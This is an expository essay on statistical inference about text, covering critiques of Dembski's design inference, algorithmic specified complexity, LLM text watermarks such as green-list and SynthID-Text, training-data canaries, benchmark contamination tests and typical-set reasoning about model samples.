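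Fitelson and colleagues use an urn to illustrate the danger of testing a hypothesis in isolation. Either 10% or 1% of the balls in the urn are green. You draw ten balls, replacing each before drawing the next, and seven are green. The probability of drawing exactly seven greens is about 9 in a million under the 10% hypothesis and about 1 in a trillion under the 1% hypothesis. Both probabilities are tiny, but you know that one of the hypotheses is true. The draw makes the 10% hypothesis about 7.5 million times better supported, relative to its rival, than it was before.

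The filter can also give contradictory results for a text and its parts. A paragraph of ten sentences with 60 bits of surprisal each has 600 bits in total, which is enough to meet the 10⁻¹⁵⁰ bound, but no single sentence comes close. If the paragraph and all its sentences were specified, someone using the filter would have to attribute the paragraph to design and every sentence in it to chance.

In another of Dembski's examples, a teacher receives two nearly identical essays from two students. Dembski treats independent work as the chance hypothesis and plagiarism as the design hypothesis. Fitelson and colleagues object that both hypotheses involve intelligent authors. Dembski says that context determines how to classify the hypotheses, but Fitelson and colleagues reply that how it does so remains a mystery.

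The likelihood comparison does not require such a classification. Nearly identical essays are quite probable if one student copied from the other, and extremely improbable if they wrote independently. But the match would also be probable if neither student had seen the other's essay and both had copied the same website or given the assignment to the same chatbot, which would return identical essays under greedy decoding if the prompts were identical. The teacher cannot tell from a verdict of "design" which of these happened.

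### Dembski's replies

Dembski answered in a two-part essay, *Another Way to Detect Design?*, published by Metanexus. On the student essays, Dembski replied in the second part that context tells us when an intelligent agent's activity has a well-defined probability distribution. For instance, about 13% of the letters in Dembski's own essay are e, as in other English texts, although an intelligent author wrote it.

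This is a fair explanation of how independent human writing can serve as a chance hypothesis. Language models assign probabilities to human writing in the same way. But "chance" then means only that a particular distribution describes how the text arose. If we reject that hypothesis, every other way of writing the essays remains possible, including plagiarism and honest writing that the distribution described badly.

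Dembski's second reply is that people who compare likelihoods must also choose an event. If the draws were fair, Caputo's exact sequence has the same probability as every other sequence, 2⁻⁴¹. Dembski argues that finding evidence of cheating requires considering the larger event of "at least 40 Democrats", and that the likelihood approach does not explain where that event comes from.

In this case, the exact sequence is enough. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the Democrats had a 95% chance of winning each draw. Caputo's sequence then has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.05, or about 0.0064, which is 14 billion times its probability under fair draws. This ratio is the same whichever year the Republicans had their single win, because the win contributes the same factor wherever it falls. Using the event "at least 40 Democrats" instead gives a ratio of about 20 billion. Dembski is right that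 the larger event matters when calculating a probability under chance alone, but comparing two fully stated hypotheses does not require it.

Comparing likelihoods requires choosing a rival hypothesis, and a person can tailor that choice to the data too. For example, a hypothesis on which Caputo wanted exactly this sequence would give it a probability of one. The remedy, as with the magician who wanted a particular series of dice rolls, is to give such a hypothesis the very low prior probability it deserves. People who compare likelihoods therefore have to choose hypotheses and priors instead of a pattern, but they can argue about those choices more openly.

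Dembski's third reply uses two urns, one with five white and five black balls and the other with seven white and three black. Someone draws 1,000 balls from one urn, replacing each after it is drawn, and all are white. The probability of this is about 10⁻³⁰¹ for the first urn and 10⁻¹⁵⁵ for the second. The likelihood ratio overwhelmingly favors the second urn, but Dembski thinks the only sensible conclusion is that nobody drew at random from either.

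Dembski is right about the conclusion, and the example is a useful warning that a likelihood ratio can strongly favor one of two hypotheses when both are false. For example, a legal notice may be 10³⁰ times as probable under a model of chatbot writing as under a model of human writing because neither model describes legal notices well.

We doubt the second urn after drawing 1,000 white balls because that number is so far from the expected 700, and because we can easily think of other explanations, such as someone choosing the balls by sight. The small probability of the result is not the reason. A particular disorderly sequence of 700 white and 300 black balls is an ordinary result from that urn, and nobody would doubt the urn because of it, yet its probability is only about 10⁻²⁶⁵, far lower than that of 1,000 whites.

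Dembski doubts that a Bayesian would have a legitimate reason to introduce such an alternative after seeing the draws. In practice, an investigator can decide in advance to count the white balls, treat an extreme count as a sign that the list of hypotheses is incomplete, and then look for the missing one. This test of chance does not by itself establish design, since a mechanical fault that kept the black balls out of reach would produce the same result. In the Fitelson example, by contrast, you know that one of the two hypotheses is true, so none is missing.

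### Measuring a pattern by the length of its description

Dembski also points out that codebreakers find their patterns after the fact, when they discover the key to an intercepted message. Nobody thinks a readable message obtained this way is a coincidence, because there are too few keys to make one likely. Suppose the intercept has 1,000 letters and there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. At Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character, roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2⁴⁷⁰⁰ letter sequences of that length are readable English. If the intercept were random, a given key would turn it into English with a probability of about 2⁻³⁷⁰⁰. Trying every key would raise this to no more than 2⁻³⁵⁷².

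The same idea applies to patterns in general if the investigator limits the length of their descriptions. There are about a million 20-bit descriptions, so an investigator who accepts any pattern with a 20-bit description has to correct for about a million patterns. Dembski, in *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, now defines a specification as a pattern with a short description. Any particular list of ten people's birthdays has a probability of about one in 4 × 10²⁵, but a list in which all ten are January 1 has a much shorter description than a list with no pattern. Dembski calculates "specified complexity" by subtracting the bits of description from the bits of improbability. For the acrostic, this is 56.4 minus 19.9, or 36.5 bits, which corresponds to the corrected probability of 10⁻¹¹.

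Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014), in *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, use a formal measure of description length called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. A string of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it, whereas a random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x | C), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can use background information C, such as a dictionary. The algorithmic specified complexity of x is then:

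ASC(x) = −log₂ p(x) − K(x | C)

Here p is the probability distribution under the chance hypothesis, so the first term is the surprisal of x. If p and C do not depend on the outcome, the probability under p that x has an ASC of at least a bits is no greater than 2⁻ᵃ. A blog post, *Proving a theorem of Ewert, Marks, and Dembski* (2014), criticizes the original proof harshly but confirms the result with a short one. Every x with an ASC of at least a satisfies

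p(x) ≤ 2⁻ᵃ × 2^(−K(x | C))

The total probability of all such sequences is therefore at most 2⁻ᵃ times the sum of 2^(−K(x | C)) over them. K is defined using a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so this sum is at most one by the Kraft inequality, a standard result about such codes. The total probability is therefore at most 2⁻ᵃ.

The proof also relates ASC to likelihood ratios. One can treat 2^(−K(x | C)) as the probability of x under a rival source that prefers sequences with short descriptions, although these probabilities may add up to less than one. ASC is then the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio between that source and chance. ASC thus gives a systematic way to reserve some probability for unknown mechanisms that favor simple patterns. Such a mechanism need not be intelligent. For example, a jammed keyboard that prints the letter k a million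 times produces output with a very high ASC.

### Problems with the measure

The score depends heavily on the chance hypothesis. Ewert and colleagues work through the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", using a computer encoding that stores each of its 43 characters in 32 bits. Their results, before subtracting the length of the decoding program, are:

| Chance hypothesis | Background information | Surprisal | Description | ASC |
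|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | Alphabet | 1,376 bits | 215 bits | 1,161 bits |
| Random letters and spaces | Alphabet | 204 bits | 215 bits | −11 bits |
| Random letters and spaces | Dictionary of 615,100 word forms | 204 bits | 179 bits | 25 bits |

The philosopher Joseph Cosgrove, in *Order, Organization, and Randomness* (2024), points out that 43 random letters in the same encoding would score as high as the sentence in the first row. The encoding uses 32 bits per character where fewer than five would do, so the high score comes from wasted bits, not from meaning. The 25 bits in the third row are also less impressive than they look, because Ewert and colleagues treat the length of the decoding program as an unspecified constant. Their Python program for decoding letters is dozens of characters long, and a program of similar length for words would take up several hundred bits if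 counted in full.

Ewert and colleagues accept that a high score is evidence only against the particular chance hypothesis under test. They illustrate this with 1,000 random bits in which ones are twice as common as zeros, and report an ASC of 343 bits under the hypothesis that both are equally common. However, they calculated the entropy in nats and treated the result as bits. The correct score is about 62 bits, which is still ample evidence against equal frequencies, even though the sequence is random.

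The same holds for language models. A paragraph of 200 tokens has about 960 characters, and its surprisal under random typing is about 4,600 bits. If the background information includes a language model that gives the paragraph a surprisal of 600 bits, a program can reconstruct the paragraph from about 600 bits of data. Its ASC relative to random typing is then about 4,000 bits, which rules out random typing but does not help decide whether a person or a machine wrote the paragraph. If the chance hypothesis is instead full sampling from that language model, the surprisal and the data needed for reconstruction are both about 600 bits, so the ASC is close to zero.

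Ewert and colleagues admit that the choice of background information is subjective, and that one can give any object a high score by choosing the information to suit it. They recommend choosing information that is independent of the object. They also acknowledge that no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program shows only that the shortest one is no longer than that, so in practice one can calculate only a lower limit on ASC.

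In the second edition of *The Design Inference* (2023), Dembski and Ewert describe Lincoln's most famous speech with the two words "Gettysburg Address". They count these words as 40 bits, compared with 7,286 bits for the text. Cosgrove objects that the phrase is a name and not a compressed version of the speech. One could just as well call a random string "Random Sequence #1" and give it a high score.

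Cosgrove's objection is right for a name invented after seeing the sequence. But if the background information already includes a library, a passage's position in that library does count as a short description. A number that picks out one of ten trillion passages takes about 43 bits. The 200 tokens from page 40 have a surprisal of 600 bits, and subtracting 43 bits, the same correction as before, leaves about 557. An investigator who added the passage to the library after seeing the output could not make this correction, because the library would no longer be independent of the output.

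Biologists have objected that the chance hypothesis is irrelevant to evolution. *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star*, a 2024 review on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology, asks under which distribution a biological structure is supposed to be improbable. It also criticizes Dembski and Ewert for not giving a tail probability, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The 2⁻ᵃ bound is a tail probability for the formal measure, so this criticism applies mainly to their informal examples. A later review on the same blog criticized those examples because phrases such as "binds ATP" are not programs and cannot compute anything. It also argued that the distribution behind the probabilities is arbitrary and unrelated to how probable a structure is under natural selection.

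### A novel without the letter e

Ernest Vincent Wright's novel *Gadsby* (1939) has more than 50,000 words and does not contain the letter e. For a rough calculation, suppose it has 200,000 letters and each letter of an ordinary novel has an independent 13% chance of being an e. The probability of avoiding e throughout is then 0.87²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰. A reader might have noticed a different missing letter, or any of a billion other oddities, but correcting for all of them would hardly change the result. Dembski cites the novel as a clear case of design, and Wright did avoid the letter deliberately.

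The filter has more difficulty with a shorter text from a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot returns a story of 500 words, or about 2,000 letters, without an e. The same calculation gives this a probability of about 10⁻¹²¹, which is above Dembski's bound of 10⁻¹⁵⁰, so the bound gives no reason to reject chance. Yet chance is a very poor explanation, because the result would be enormously more probable if someone had asked for a story without the letter e.

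Even without a request, the output could lack the letter e because the operator changed the decoding policy to give every token containing an e a probability of zero. The absence of e would then be certain, and someone who knew this would stop at the third step of the filter and attribute it to regularity. But design would be an equally good label, because a person chose the rule. Someone may also have run an ordinary story through a program that deletes every e, which would leave broken words such as "th" and "hous". Fluent prose rules out the deletion program but is compatible with either a request or a changed decoding policy. An investigator would have to see the prompt and the decoding settings to tell which it was.

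## Watermarks and planted strings as patterns fixed in advance

An investigator who chooses the pattern before the text exists has no specification problem, because the text cannot have influenced the choice. If the choice is also random and secret, a writer who does not know it can match it only by chance. The probability of a chance match depends on how the investigator made the random choice, so calculating it requires no model of human writing. Developers use this idea to watermark their models' output, and researchers use it to test whether a model trained on a particular document.

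### A green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a watermark that favors a changing, secret part of the vocabulary. For each new token, the private version of their scheme works roughly as follows:

1. A program combines a secret key with the preceding token, or the last few tokens, to produce a number that looks random.
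2. This number determines a split of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same split.
3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token before the softmax, which multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by e^δ.
4. The model samples a token from the altered distribution, and the process starts again with a new split.

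Anyone with the key can recreate the split at each position of a finished text and count the green tokens, without the model or the prompt. The null hypothesis is that the writer had "no knowledge of the red list rule". If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, such a writer's T tokens should include about γT green ones. For G green tokens, the test statistic is the number of standard deviations above that expectation:

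z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that 140 of a passage's 200 tokens are green. For a passage of this length written without the key, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z is 40 / 7.07, or 5.66. About eight in a billion such passages would have a z at least this high.

The test uses only the colors of the passage's 200 tokens, so the calculation doesn't depend on how likely the model was to generate the passage. If the watermark gives each token a 70% chance of being green, this series of colors is 0.7¹⁴⁰ × 0.3⁶⁰ / 0.5²⁰⁰, or about 14 million, times as probable with the watermark as without it.

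Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which should happen to about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with about 500 passages of roughly 200 tokens for each setting. With half the vocabulary green and full sampling, they detected these shares of the marked passages:

| δ | Detected at z > 4 | Detected at z > 5 |
|---|---|---|
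| 1 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

There were no false positives among about 500 human texts at these settings, but that shows only that the false-positive rate is probably below 0.6%. The figure of 3 in 100,000 comes from the calculation, so it is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

### When the calculation fails

One assumption is that the number of green tokens follows a normal distribution. This makes little difference for 140 green tokens out of 200, where the exact binomial probability is 7.5 in 10⁹. The assumption is less accurate for short texts and small green lists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example in which a quarter of the vocabulary is green and 28 of 36 tokens are green, and they put its probability at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The exact binomial probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is nearly 800 times higher but still tiny.

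*A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports measured false-positive rates above the z-test's theoretical guarantee. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses a scheme that colors each token independently instead of fixing the size of the green list, so the binomial test is strictly valid.

The more important assumption is that the colors at different positions are independent. If the split depends only on the preceding token, "Obama" has the same color every time it follows "Barack", so an article that repeats the name fifty times yields fifty identical results from one random draw.

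A song that repeats a 20-token refrain ten times has 200 tokens but only 20 independent colors, provided no pair of neighboring tokens repeats within the refrain. It will contain at least 140 green tokens whenever at least 14 of those 20 colors are green, which happens by chance 5.8% of the time. A detector that treated all 200 tokens as independent would calculate that probability as 8 in 10⁹.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. The refrain would then have 14 green tokens out of 20 and a z of 1.79, far too low to flag. They also suggest basing the split on more preceding tokens, since longer sequences recur less often. Repetition across documents can also cause false positives. A stock phrase that happens to be green under a developer's key is green in every form letter that contains it, so false positives can cluster in one kind of writing even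 if they are rare overall.

The tester must also correct for the number of keys tried. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose letting the generator choose among several keys, so the detector has to try them all. With 100 keys, the Bonferroni correction raises a probability of 8 in 10⁹ to at most 8 in 10⁷.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

A watermark influences the model's choice of words, so it has little effect where the model has almost no choice. Suppose only two words are possible at each step, one green and one red, and δ is 2. If the model assigns them equal probability, the watermark raises the chance of the green word from 50% to 88%. About 28 such tokens are enough for an expected z of 4.

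Now suppose that one word has a probability of 99%. If it is red, the watermark raises the green word's chance only from 1% to about 7%. If it is green, the model would almost certainly have chosen it anyway. Since the favored word is equally likely to be either color, about 53% of tokens will be green on average, and reaching an expected z of 4 takes about 3,450 tokens.

In the OPT experiment at δ = 2, the missed passages mostly had low entropy. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, they detected the watermark in all 375 that remained. They also noticed that the failures typically involved memorized text. In one example, the model continued a newspaper report on a football club almost word for word, and the watermarked output had a z-score of −1.13. When a model reproduces its training data, its output can therefore lack a detectable watermark.

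Alignment tuning adds to the problem, because it often makes a model's answers more predictable.

### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. The program selects each token through a knockout tournament. It first combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a random seed, which it uses to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round.

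For a three-round tournament, the program draws eight candidates from the model's next-token distribution, possibly with repeats, and pairs them at random. In each first-round pair, a token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and the program breaks ties at random. The program then pairs the four winners and compares their second values, and compares the last two tokens by their third values. The winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments.

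The detector recomputes these values for the tokens in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In a single round between two different words, the winner has a 1 unless both words are 0, so its expected value is 0.75. If both draws produced the same word, the expected value stays at 0.5. In the earlier example of four words that could follow "I wrote a", two random draws match 36.5% of the time, so one round raises the average to about 0.66. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the average rises only to about 0.505.

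When each match has two candidates, a token's probability, averaged over all possible seeds, equals the probability the model gave it. The text therefore has ordinary surprisal for a reader without the key. For someone with the key, it is much more probable than other texts that read equally well. The test depends on the difference between these two distributions.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an early watermark of this general kind in 2022. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he explains that nearly every model output comes from a "cloud of exponentially many possibilities", all about equally good, so a watermark can steer the choice among them with little loss of quality.

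Dathathri and colleagues compared user ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses, nearly 20 million in total, and found no loss of quality. The experiment did not measure how often the detector makes mistakes.

### Watermarks in use in 2026

The European Union's AI Act has encouraged much wider use of watermarks. Its transparency obligations apply from August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code to help companies meet them. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks and describes a detector in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organizations.

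OpenAI took a more limited approach in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks and let developers elsewhere turn the watermark on. Only approved researchers and expert organizations can apply to use the detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

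OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, limits how much the key can influence each choice, so that some ordinary randomness remains. Its detector, described in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026), uses the key to give each token a score Y between 0 and 1, then adds up −ln(1 − Y) over all tokens. In text written without the key, every value of Y is equally likely. For 200 unmarked tokens, the total averages 200 and, if the scores are independent, exceeds about 234 only 1% of the time. Marked tokens tend to have higher scores, which raise the total.

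Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain, in its basic form, needs more text for detection than some earlier watermarks when the model's output is predictable. Let Δ be the probability that the next token is not the most likely one. For unedited text, the number of tokens needed grows roughly as 1/Δ² for textGrain and as 1/Δ for the Gumbel-max watermark, a scheme in which the key fully determines each choice. At Δ = 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 tokens compared with 100, ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify.

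Rijo gives OpenAI's own detection figures for a target false-positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI reported "substantially lower" rates for mathematics, where word choice is more constrained.

If the detector meets its target, a positive result on a 200-token psychology passage is about 80 times more probable for marked text than for unmarked text. This is much weaker evidence than the ratio of 14 million in the green-list example, partly because OpenAI's tool reports only whether it found a mark. It gives the same answer for a total barely above the threshold as for one far above it, although the higher total is much stronger evidence.

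A negative result on such a passage has a probability of 20% if the text is marked and 99% if it is not, so it reduces the odds of an intact OpenAI watermark by a factor of about five. It provides almost no evidence about whether another company's model wrote the text, because other companies use different keys. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reported in August that Anthropic had not published false-positive or false-negative rates, which anyone would need to calculate a similar ratio for Claude's detector.

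### What a mark shows about a text

In an August 2026 blog post, Goedecke points out that a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark by accident. The watermark's key gives it this advantage over detectors that judge only how predictable a text is. A high enough watermark score is strong evidence that the text, or much of it, passed through a system that used the key.

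A watermark does not show who had the ideas or why they used the system. If a woman writes a report in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the English text carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word. If she asks it only to correct the punctuation of an English report, Anthropic says there may be too few changes for the mark to register. Anthropic also says that the mark cannot identify a user or a conversation, and that a positive result does not distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

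A watermark may be missing for many innocent reasons. The passage may be short or factual, it may come from a model that did not support watermarks at the time, someone may have combined it with other writing, or a person may have written it.

Testing whether a model has a watermark is a different problem when the tester does not have the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. He prompted the model to copy a sentence and then pick one of four words, and checked whether its preferences among the words changed with the preceding text. He found no watermark in any of ten configurations, although the same test detected the watermark he had added to a small open model.

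Desyatirikov then showed that a small change in how the open model's watermark treated words from the prompt kept the test from detecting it, even though the watermark was still active. This could explain the result on Claude, whose settings are secret. A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable's choices but not in those of two other Claude models, which Anthropic did not list as watermarked at the time. The planned analysis still classed the result as "inconclusive", partly because Fable had refused many requests, and more often for some contexts than others. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of about the same size. After Anthropic listed the other two Claude models as watermarked, one of them began to show a shift like Fable's without refusing any requests, which favors the watermark explanation.

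### Canaries in training data

A secret can also go into a model's training data instead of its output. A canary is a random string planted in a document to find out later whether a model memorized it. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes a test in which researchers fill a chosen format with random values, insert the result into the training data and train the model. The researchers applied their method to Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails.

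Suppose the canary is "The access number is" followed by nine random digits. After training, the researchers calculate the generation probability of the phrase with each of the billion possible numbers, and rank the numbers from most to least probable. The canary's exposure is:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true number)

There are 10⁹ candidates, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, log₂(1) is zero, so the exposure is about 30 bits. A rank of 1,000 would give about 20 bits, and a rank in the middle of the list would give 1 bit.

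If the model learned nothing about the planted number, the number's rank is equally likely to be anywhere from one to a billion. The probability of an exposure of at least e bits is then at most 2⁻ᵉ, and the probability of ranking first is one in a billion. This holds even if the model assigns much higher probability to familiar sequences such as 123456789, because the researchers drew the planted number at random, with every number equally likely. If they had picked a birthday or a famous number, it could have ranked high because of its popularity.

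Exposure can reveal memorization that does not appear in the model's answers. A number could rank first out of a billion and still be so improbable that the model would almost never write it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuning data, therefore uses two measurements. One checks whether the secret code appears in the model's output, and the other compares the code's probability with those of alternative codes to find weaker traces of memorization.

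The score depends on the number of candidates, so a four-digit code that ranks first has an exposure of only 13.3 bits. Calculating a billion probabilities can also take a lot of computation. Researchers can instead compare the planted number with 999 others drawn at random. The probability that it ranks first by luck is one in 1,000, so ranking first provides about 10 bits of evidence. Reporting only the best of 1,000 canaries would cancel that evidence, since one of them would be expected to rank first by luck.

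A high exposure is strong evidence that the training data contained the planted number, but it does not show how the number got there. A publisher who plants a canary in a novel and later finds it in a model cannot tell from the score whether the developer used the publisher's website, a pirated copy or a forum post that quoted the page. The score also does not show that the model memorized the rest of the novel. A low exposure is weaker evidence that the number was absent, because a model may train on a string without retaining a measurable trace of it.

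### The published order of a benchmark

Most documents do not contain a canary, but some contain an arbitrary choice that can serve the same purpose. One example is the order of the questions in a benchmark, a test that researchers use to compare models. If a model saw the questions during training, its score may overstate its ability, a problem called contamination. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the question order to test for contamination without access to the training data.

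Many benchmarks are exchangeable, which means that their questions were equally likely to appear in any order. A model that never saw the published file should therefore not systematically assign its order a higher probability than other orders, but a model that memorized part of the file may do so, because each question helps it predict the next.

In a simple version of the test, a researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole benchmark in its published order and in 999 random orders. Without contamination, the published order has a one in 1,000 chance of being the most probable. There are about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways to arrange 1,000 questions, but a random sample is enough. Every version contains the same questions, so it does not matter whether they are easy to predict. The shuffled copies provide the comparison, so the test does not need matched text that the model has not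 seen, as later tests of memorization do.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* reports that the method can detect contamination in a 1.4-billion-parameter model using a benchmark of 1,000 examples, sometimes even when the data appeared only a few times in training. The paper found little evidence of widespread contamination in four popular models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks at a significance level of 0.001 and reported contamination in every model tested except the base version of Gemma. The flagged datasets included PAWS-X, XCOPA, XQUAD and XRISAWOZ. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) also uses this test.

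These results depend on exchangeability. If a benchmark's questions are sorted by topic, numbered or grouped by passage, the published order may be easier to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them. Shuffling whole groups instead of single questions can solve the problem of grouped questions. Testing many models on many datasets also requires a correction, since 100 tests at a level of 0.001 have up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

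When the assumption holds, a significant result is evidence that the model trained on the questions in their published order. It does not measure how much this training raised the model's score, or show that the developer included the benchmark deliberately. A model that trained on a shuffled or reworded copy could have memorized all the answers without producing a significant result.

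## Why the most probable text is not the typical text

Most texts contain no watermark, canary or published question order. To judge whether such a text is an ordinary sample from a model, an investigator has to use the probabilities that the model assigns. A model's ordinary output is almost never its most probable text, just as many flips of a biased coin almost never produce the most probable sequence.

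### A coin that lands heads 90% of the time

If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times, the single most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 in 100,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails has a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 8 in 10¹⁵, which is about 3.5 billion times lower. But there are about 17 trillion ways to place the ten tails, so the chance of getting exactly 90 heads is about 13%.

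| Tails | Probability of one such sequence | Number of sequences | Total probability | Surprisal per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.003% | 0.15 bits |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 3.4% | 0.31 bits |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 13.2% | 0.47 bits |
| 15 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3% | 0.63 bits |
| 20 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 0.79 bits |

The coin's entropy is 0.47 bits per toss, which equals the average surprisal of a sequence with ten tails. The typical set contains every sequence whose average surprisal is within a chosen margin of the entropy. With a margin of 0.1 bits, these are the sequences with 7 to 13 tails, and the coin produces one of them 76% of the time. The all-heads sequence is not in the set because its average surprisal is too low. With 1,000 tosses and the same margin, the coin produces a sequence in the typical set about 99.9%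 of the time.

This is an example of the asymptotic equipartition property. The probability that a sample falls in the typical set approaches one as the sample gets longer, however narrow the margin. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) explains that a source with entropy H has about 2ⁿᴴ typical sequences of length n, which carry almost all of the probability. Each therefore has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿᴴ. These probabilities can still differ greatly, and a sequence with 7 tails is about 530,000 times as probable as one with 13. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) adds that sequences outside the set may vary wildly in probability, but that one can ignore them as a group.

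### A version for language models

Coin tosses are independent, but a language model's next-token distribution depends on all the text before it. Yang and colleagues note that the standard theorem assumes a stationary source, one whose statistics stay the same over time, and that a language model is not such a source.

Mudireddy and colleagues avoid this assumption by comparing each text with its own target. At each position n, the model's next-token distribution pₙ has entropy H(pₙ). They prove that for a long sample, the average surprisal per token, which they call the log-perplexity, is very likely to be close to the average of these entropies along the same text.

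The proof follows the difference dₙ between the surprisal of token n and H(pₙ):

1. Entropy is expected surprisal, so the expected value of dₙ is zero, whatever the text so far.
2. When the model draws token n, all earlier differences are already fixed. The product of dₙ and any earlier difference therefore also has an expected value of zero, and the variance of the sum of the differences equals the sum of their variances. This is true of independent coin tosses too, but here it holds however strongly the tokens depend on one another.
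3. If no surprisal can exceed G bits, each variance is at most G², so the variance of the average over N tokens is at most G²/N.
4. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses a quantity's variance to limit how often it strays far from its mean, then gives

P(|average surprisal − average entropy| > ε) ≤ G² / (Nε²)

The right side shrinks toward zero as N grows. Mudireddy and colleagues suggest that practical models never give a possible token a probability below about 10⁻¹⁰, which makes G about 33 bits. With that value, samples must be about 88,000 tokens long to guarantee that 95% of them come within half a bit of their entropy.

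To get a more useful limit for shorter texts, they replace G with the actual spread of surprisal at each step. Let λₙ be the standard deviation of surprisal under pₙ, and let λ = (1/N)√(λ₁² + … + λ_N²). Their finite-length bound is:

P(|average surprisal − average entropy| > αλ) ≤ 1/α²

If every λₙ is 3 bits, λ is 0.095 bits for a text of 1,000 tokens. The chance that a sample's average surprisal is more than 3λ, or 0.28 bits, from its average entropy is at most one in nine. If the deviations followed a normal distribution, the chance would be about 0.3%.

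This bound does not hold for every possible model. Mudireddy and colleagues derive it informally from a simpler model that draws each token independently from the same series of distributions. In a real model, λ itself depends on which tokens come up. A model could, for example, sample normally until its average surprisal is more than 3λ from the entropy, and from then on write only tokens with a probability of one. Its deviation and λ would then shrink together, so a long enough text would almost certainly end up outside the 3λ range. Real models are unlikely to behave like this, so the bound can still serve as a guide.

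The experiments fit the theorem well. Mudireddy and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 (512 tokens at a time) and Llama 3.1 8B (up to 10,240 tokens), using top-k sampling with k = 100. In every run they plotted, average surprisal stayed within 2λ of average entropy. They chose these runs from a few hundred, but also show six runs with consecutive random seeds as evidence that they did not pick the best ones. Yang and colleagues ran a similar check on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several datasets, and the gap between surprisal and entropy vanished as the outputs got longer.

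### Texts that are too predictable

Mudireddy and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to score an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT. Both had an average surprisal several λ above the average entropy, too high for ordinary Llama samples. The excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* that Llama had memorized and an excerpt from *The Great Gatsby* each had an average surprisal several λ below the average entropy. A two-sided test would reject all four texts as ordinary samples, but a test for high surprisal alone would accept the two book excerpts.

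Text can be too predictable to be a typical sample from a model. In a simplified case, the model gives the book's next token a probability of 99% at every step and one other token 1%. The entropy is then 0.081 bits per token, but the surprisal of the book's token is only 0.014 bits. A sample of 1,000 tokens would include the unlikely token about ten times on average, while the book never includes it. A sample would match the book for 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts. The book is therefore the most probable sequence but not a typical one, like a run of all heads from a coin biased toward heads.

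This test avoids the lottery objection because the average surprisal of a long sample is almost always close to its average entropy, and an investigator can set the allowed gap between the two before seeing the text.

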